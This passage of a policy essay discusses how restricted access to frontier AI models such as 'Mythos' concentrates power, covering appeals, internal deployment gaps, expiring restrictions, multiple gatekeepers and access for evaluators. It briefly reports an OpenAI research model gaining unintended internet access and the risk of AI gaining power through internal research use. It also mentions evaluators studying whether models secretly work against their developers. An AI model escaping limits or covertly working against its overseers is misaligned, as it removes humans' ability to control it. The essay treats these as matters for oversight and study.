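Commerce could improve matters sooner by asking an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside government agencies, to hear a developer's objection within a week. The testing centre and the developer would each present their results. Commerce can borrow such judges from other departments under the same law that exempts its export controls from ordinary review. The judge would still be part of the executive branch, but would not have signed the order or negotiated with the company.

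Applicants to company programmes need a simpler procedure. A second reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI who had no part in the first decision could easily correct a misread certificate. But a drug start-up that wants to use Mythos in a field where Anthropic plans its own research would have good reason to want a reviewer from outside the company.

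## How to keep restricted access from concentrating power

A fair appeal can correct a mistaken refusal, but it doesn't change who writes the rules or who already has the model. Even if every applicant were judged correctly, restricted access could make a few companies and one government much more powerful than everyone else. This happens most directly when a developer keeps using a model that it won't sell. Restriction can also favour the developer's early partners, companies large enough to influence the rules, and countries on good terms with the US government.

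### The gap between internal and public models

The forecaster Eli Lifland warned in *Beware delaying public deployment* (late June 2026) that if a company delays a model's release but lets its own staff use it for AI research, the model helps build its successor before the public has access. Lifland worries that a small group, or an AI with goals of its own, could gain extreme power. In both cases, the dangerous step may come before release, because an AI that automates research can shape the goals of the next one. A safety test just before launch could therefore be too late. Lifland tentatively recommends that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal use.

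According to Lifland, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company offered it to partners. Staff therefore had a model of that class for 105 days before the public could buy one, Fable 5. Counting from the announcement of Mythos gives only 63 days because it leaves out the six weeks of internal use.

The same delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months and releases each one two months later. Its staff are one model ahead of the public half the time and level with it the other half. If new models start arriving every month, the same two-month delay keeps the staff two models ahead all the time. (These numbers are invented.)

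In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and running agents. Model 2 seems to have been only modestly stronger than Mythos 5. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's review of the disclosure, quotes the company as calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell, so it doesn't necessarily consider an unreleased model too dangerous.

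By November the gap was reportedly much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that people were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to translate into a test score. Some evidence is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

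Some people Mills spoke to would keep the strongest models inside the companies that develop them and sell products made with them, in fields such as science and business. A drug company can now use Claude to pursue its own idea for a drug. If Anthropic sold only the results, it would decide which ideas to pursue, and it already plans drug programmes of its own. AI developers would then compete with the customers they now supply.

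### Early partners and large firms

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners. It could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its systems, while most of its rivals could not. Some of the benefit spread to those rivals through fixes to shared open-source software, which protect everyone who installs them, but fixes to a bank's private code protect only that bank.

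The advantage is bigger when partners can use the model for ordinary work. A software company that gets a better coding model two months early can ship products that its competitors can't yet build. Nobody has shown that a Glasswing partner gained customers this way, and most partners got the model for security work. The risk will increase if AI companies limit general-purpose models to partners for longer.

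Large developers also learn the rules sooner. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its testing framework in August. A company that attends the briefing can prepare its next model for the review and object to anything it can't meet, while a start-up that was left out may not know what to object to. The reported exemption for open-weight models would spare some small developers the review, but not a start-up that wants to host its own model instead of releasing the weights.

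Larger companies have an advantage even when the rules are public. In a hypothetical example, a review that costs $500,000 in staff time and testing would take 0.005% of a company's annual revenue if it brings in $10 billion, and 5% if it brings in $10 million. The larger company may even welcome the expense if it discourages new competitors.

### What other countries obtained

Leicht writes that in April, officials in allied capitals found only a limited selection of American corporations on the first list of Glasswing partners. Some countries did better later in the year.

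| Place | What it obtained in 2026 | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before launch, and Google DeepMind plans to give a British biosecurity lab trusted access | A test of a model by officials doesn't let hospitals or banks use it |
| Japan | The government and several financial institutions got Mythos in early June | Any assurance that Washington would not interrupt access |
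| European Union | The AI Office gained legal power to demand access for evaluations, and sent information requests to more than 30 companies | A right for European businesses to use restricted models |
| India and others | Organisations in more than 15 countries joined Glasswing in June | A say in the choice, which Anthropic made without naming the new partners |

The June suspension showed that these arrangements guaranteed little, because it cut off allies along with everyone else, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

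For *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs asked the State Department whether such measures contradicted Pax Silica, an American effort to build AI coalitions. A representative replied that protecting critical technologies was compatible with "ensuring American technology dominance". That reply would reassure an ally only if the ally were sure it belonged to the protected group.

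Leicht warns that citizens of countries with frontier AI could become much wealthier and safer than everyone else. He writes that unequal gains from past industrial revolutions led to mass migration, renewed conflicts and unstable democracies. A delay of a few weeks would hardly have such effects. The warning applies better if the companies never sell their strongest models, because other countries would then fall further behind with each generation of models.

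### The critics' case and the security reply

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made many of these arguments before any of this happened. In it, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, opposed plans to license the development of advanced models. He reasoned that a general-purpose model can't be made incapable of harm, so regulators who demand safety would end up letting the public use only a restricted service. People inside the company that built the model would keep the full version, which they could modify and use to build a better one. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal the model, join the company or join the licensing board.

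Howard proposed regulating harmful uses of AI instead of restricting access to it. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would add safeguards to dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. He thought most people would use powerful models to create and protect, so giving many people access would produce more defenders than attackers.

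Events have supported Howard on the gap between insiders and the public, and on the incentive to get around restrictions. Kutuzov's *Particularly dangerous* cites a Bloomberg source as saying that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. But Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That argument is much harder to defend after 20 September, when, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an OpenAI research model still in training got limited internet access through a configuration fault.

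In June, John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), called the government's actions a "power grab". He told Combs that a few people could soon control a powerful "expressive technology" without democratic accountability. His objection applies to secret lists of approved users even if every organisation on them is a sensible choice.

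David Sacks is more worried about regulatory capture and losing the AI race to China. Removing American restrictions would address both worries, but it wouldn't necessarily spread power within the United States, because a company could win the race with a model that only its employees may use.

The security counterargument is that wide access also gives power to people who want to do harm. A hundred thousand well-intentioned biologists can't necessarily stop one who releases a virus. A catastrophe could also lead governments to take emergency powers that concentrate control far more than a temporary restriction would. Lifland accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, though he considered the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low.

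The reply is strongest in biology. Lifland thinks attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that developers can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders as much. This supports blocking particular abilities, but not letting a company's staff use the whole model for a year while nobody else can.

OpenAI's leaders offer another defence in a proposal for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Competition has helped buyers of public models, since OpenAI and Anthropic now charge the same for their best ones. But if every competitor keeps its strongest model to itself, competition does nothing for the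 public, and three or four companies hold the power instead of one.

### Whether wide access would spread power

Suppose a university gets the weights of the best model in the world. It has one server with eight specialised chips, which can run 20 copies at once. The developer has 10,000 such servers and can run 200,000 copies. (These numbers are invented.) Both have the same model, but the developer can do 10,000 times as much work with it.

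How much computing power matters depends on the task. A hospital that wants to check its own code, or a newspaper that wants to test a minister's claim, may need to run only a few copies of a model, so access alone gives them most of what they want. Searching all the world's software for flaws, or running thousands of AI experiments, takes far more computing power. On those tasks, access alone would do little to close the gap between a university and the developer.

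Howard expected ordinary people to close this gap by pooling their computers. In 2023 he wrote that the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI. Since then the largest open-weight models have become too large for home computers, and Anthropic alone has committed almost $900 billion to computing power. Pooling might still work for smaller models, but it no longer looks like a way to match the leading AI developers.

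Wide access to AI models does more to protect people from being powerless than to make them equal. A country that can run a good model can defend its networks and check what a foreign company tells it, even if it can't compete in AI research. To make people more equal, governments would have to spread computing power as well, for example by reserving some for universities and public services. This would be expensive while chips are scarce, and whoever allocated the chips would become another gatekeeper.

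### Restrictions that expire

The simplest remedy is to make every restriction end on a fixed date unless someone renews it with new evidence. Otherwise, an official or company can keep a restriction going by doing nothing. If the ban on writing exploits had been set to expire six months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic would have had to justify renewing it in early October, shortly before open-weight models were likely to catch up.

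The first date should be early, because forecasts of how long a restriction will be useful can be badly wrong. In April, an Anthropic representative expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test in less than three months.

Reviews cost money, and reviewers may get into the habit of approving renewals. An official who lets a restriction lapse will be blamed if an attack follows, while hardly anyone will notice the research that a renewal prevented. One answer is to let the original decision-maker renew a restriction once and then require an outside body to approve any further extension.

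The time limit should run from the day staff first use the model for real work. Otherwise a company can avoid it by not announcing the model. For Mythos Preview, this rule would have started the time limit 42 days earlier.

Expiry dates also create a security problem, because criminals can wait for them. An agency can reduce the risk by letting a restriction lapse in stages, first for identified users and then for everyone. The lapse should apply only to hosted models, so that no one has to publish a model's weights because a committee missed a deadline.

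### The same danger test for staff and customers

If a model is too dangerous for vetted partners, the company should have to explain why its own staff can use it safely. The safeguards for staff and partners can differ, because a company knows its employees and has less reason to worry that one of them is a criminal asking for an exploit. But employees may connect the model to systems that customers can't reach. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI recognises this increases the risk.

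In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests and added monitoring that followed each task from start to finish, then restored limited access. The episode is a good argument for testing internal use separately and for allowing some of it, since staff found the failures by using the model.

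The law is patchy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four laws and bills as they stood in January.

| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use | The company decides whether a change to a model is big enough to require a new assessment |
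| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | Important terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers, and again no independent check |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Nothing that regulators can enforce until release | A company could use a model internally for years |

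Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors inside power plants, while AI regulators mostly know only what companies choose to tell them. Internal models also change continuously, so regulators may learn little from a January test about the model staff are using in March. Lifland notes that SB 53 requires a public report on catastrophic risks before a frontier model's release. This makes release more burdensome relative to keeping the model in-house.

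Companies could start by disclosing more about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information: what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Companies could share some of this privately with regulators. Disclosure would at least show how wide the gap in access is, though it wouldn't narrow it.

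A stricter rule would require a company to pass the test before it uses a model for AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further in one respect by arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also limit internal research.

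Any such rule slows a careful company while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's leaders want common standards for this reason, but InfoCom reports that they did not specify who would enforce them.

Lifland thinks a company whose model can nearly or fully automate AI research should ideally reverse the usual order and release it to the public before using it for that research, so that outsiders can see what is coming. But a release would also make the model available to competitors and criminals, and Lifland says a model too risky to deploy may be too risky to train. A workable compromise is to let staff test and repair an untested model but not use it to build the next one.

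### Several gatekeepers

Requiring more than one organisation to approve access would make it harder for a company or government to favour its friends. The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly refuse 10% of genuine applicants and wrongly approve 10% of impostors, and that their mistakes are independent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Genuine applicants refused | Impostors approved |
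|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A two-thirds vote among three reviewers makes fewer mistakes than a single reviewer, both in admitting applicants who should be rejected and in rejecting applicants who should be admitted. The reviewers could be the developer, an independent technical body and a public authority. None of them could admit or exclude anyone alone, so the developer couldn't shut out a competitor and an official couldn't shut out a critic.

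Real reviewers would make some of the same mistakes. If all three trust the same forged passport, three votes are no better than one. The scheme triples the cost of each review and slows the decision. It would also offer little protection against an order like the one in June, because a government with export-control powers can overrule any panel. Congress would have to limit those powers too.

Having more gatekeepers increases the risk of a security breach. If each of three gatekeepers has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is nearly 6%. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos even when Anthropic was still choosing almost everyone who could use it.

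The damage from a breach depends on what the gatekeepers hold. If each has a copy of the weights, a thief can steal the model by breaching the least secure gatekeeper. If they only vote on applications, and the model stays on one company's servers, a thief who breaches a gatekeeper gets applicants' documents at worst. Many gatekeepers can therefore share the power to decide who gets access without holding copies of the model. They should also keep as few documents as possible, since a list of people with access to a dangerous model is valuable to criminals.

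### Equal terms for small firms and public bodies

A developer could charge everyone at a given tier the same price, apply the same criteria to everyone and reserve some capacity for small organisations. Under its framework, the government could likewise brief any developer that asks and pay for low-revenue developers' tests.

Treating every applicant identically won't be enough. A rural hospital can't spare someone for a week to fill in forms, and it may have no security team to use Mythos if it gets access. A hospital association could apply once for 200 members and employ a few specialists to scan the members' systems. The members would share the cost, and the developer would have only one account to check.

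Small organisations are often easier to hack, so admitting more of them gives criminals more accounts to steal. Developers can avoid much of this risk by giving small organisations finished patches instead of direct access to the model, as Anthropic does through Claude Security. This is a good way to protect a hospital, but it doesn't help a start-up compete with an early partner that can prompt the model freely. For general-purpose models, a fairer rule would be to keep the partner stage short and let partners use the model only for defence and testing. That limit would be hard to enforce, because a company's engineers could use the same account for other work.

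### Access for evaluators and safety researchers

Outside evaluators can tell the public about models that only a developer's staff can use, if the developer gives them access. In September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

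ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the firms may get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.

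But the assessors get less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessments were narrow, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved beforehand contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee may well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such programmes, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

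The publication terms are mixed. Zvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This is important because it lets readers see that something is missing.

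The November agreements do little for the many safety researchers who need access to a model to speed up their own work on controlling AI, rather than to evaluate it. If the developer's staff have a much stronger assistant than outside researchers do, the outside researchers will fall behind and may struggle even to check the company's claims.

A law could guarantee approved safety organisations access to the strongest model that a developer's staff use for research, at cost and within a fixed number of days. Access should last for a set term, so that the developer can't punish a critical report by ending it early. Each extra organisation does increase the risk that a model or trade secret will leak. To limit that risk, the law could start with the few groups whose work depends most on access, and require them to use the model on the developer's own machines. This would make leaks less likely,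 but it would also make the groups more dependent on the company they were judging.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Countries without frontier developers can try to negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models. Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap or dedicated energy to American companies that build data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts to keep supplying the models. If a company broke its contract, the host country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. If the US government tried to restrict access, companies with money at stake would lobby against it.

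The lobbying is the more plausible protection. Anthropic would probably have obeyed the June order even if a foreign data centre had been at risk, so the hope is that officials would hesitate to issue such an order. But the host country would find the threat to cut the power awkward to use, because its own hospitals and businesses might depend on that data centre.

The bargain also favours countries with spare energy and land, and new data centres take years to make a difference. Leicht warns that model weights could be stolen from a poorly protected foreign data centre, and that many countries haven't begun to think about this. They would have to pay for guards, secure hardware and background checks before an American company could sensibly agree. A host could instead accept guaranteed service from servers in the United States, which would keep the weights safer but make the service easier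 for Washington to interrupt.

### Pooled access for allied countries

Allied countries could also negotiate together. A group might offer several sites and a large market in return for early access for its hospitals, banks and utilities. It could share one testing team and one list of approved defenders. The US government would find it harder to cut off the whole group than one member, and no member would have to seek each favour separately.

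One shared scheme might also leak less than 15 national ones, since developers would have fewer gatekeepers to check. But that depends on the members accepting common security rules. If each country can add whomever it likes to the list, criminals and spies will look for the country with the weakest checks. The members would also have to agree on whose hospitals get access first, which may be difficult if a developer offers only 50 places.

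A pool cannot make an American company defy American law, so it needs a fallback. Leicht thinks countries like these should keep some ability to build models themselves. A cheaper first step would be to buy enough shared computing power to run the best open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated to be about four months behind the best closed ones on average in early 2026. During a suspension, hospitals would have a worse model than American hospitals, but nobody could switch it off from abroad.
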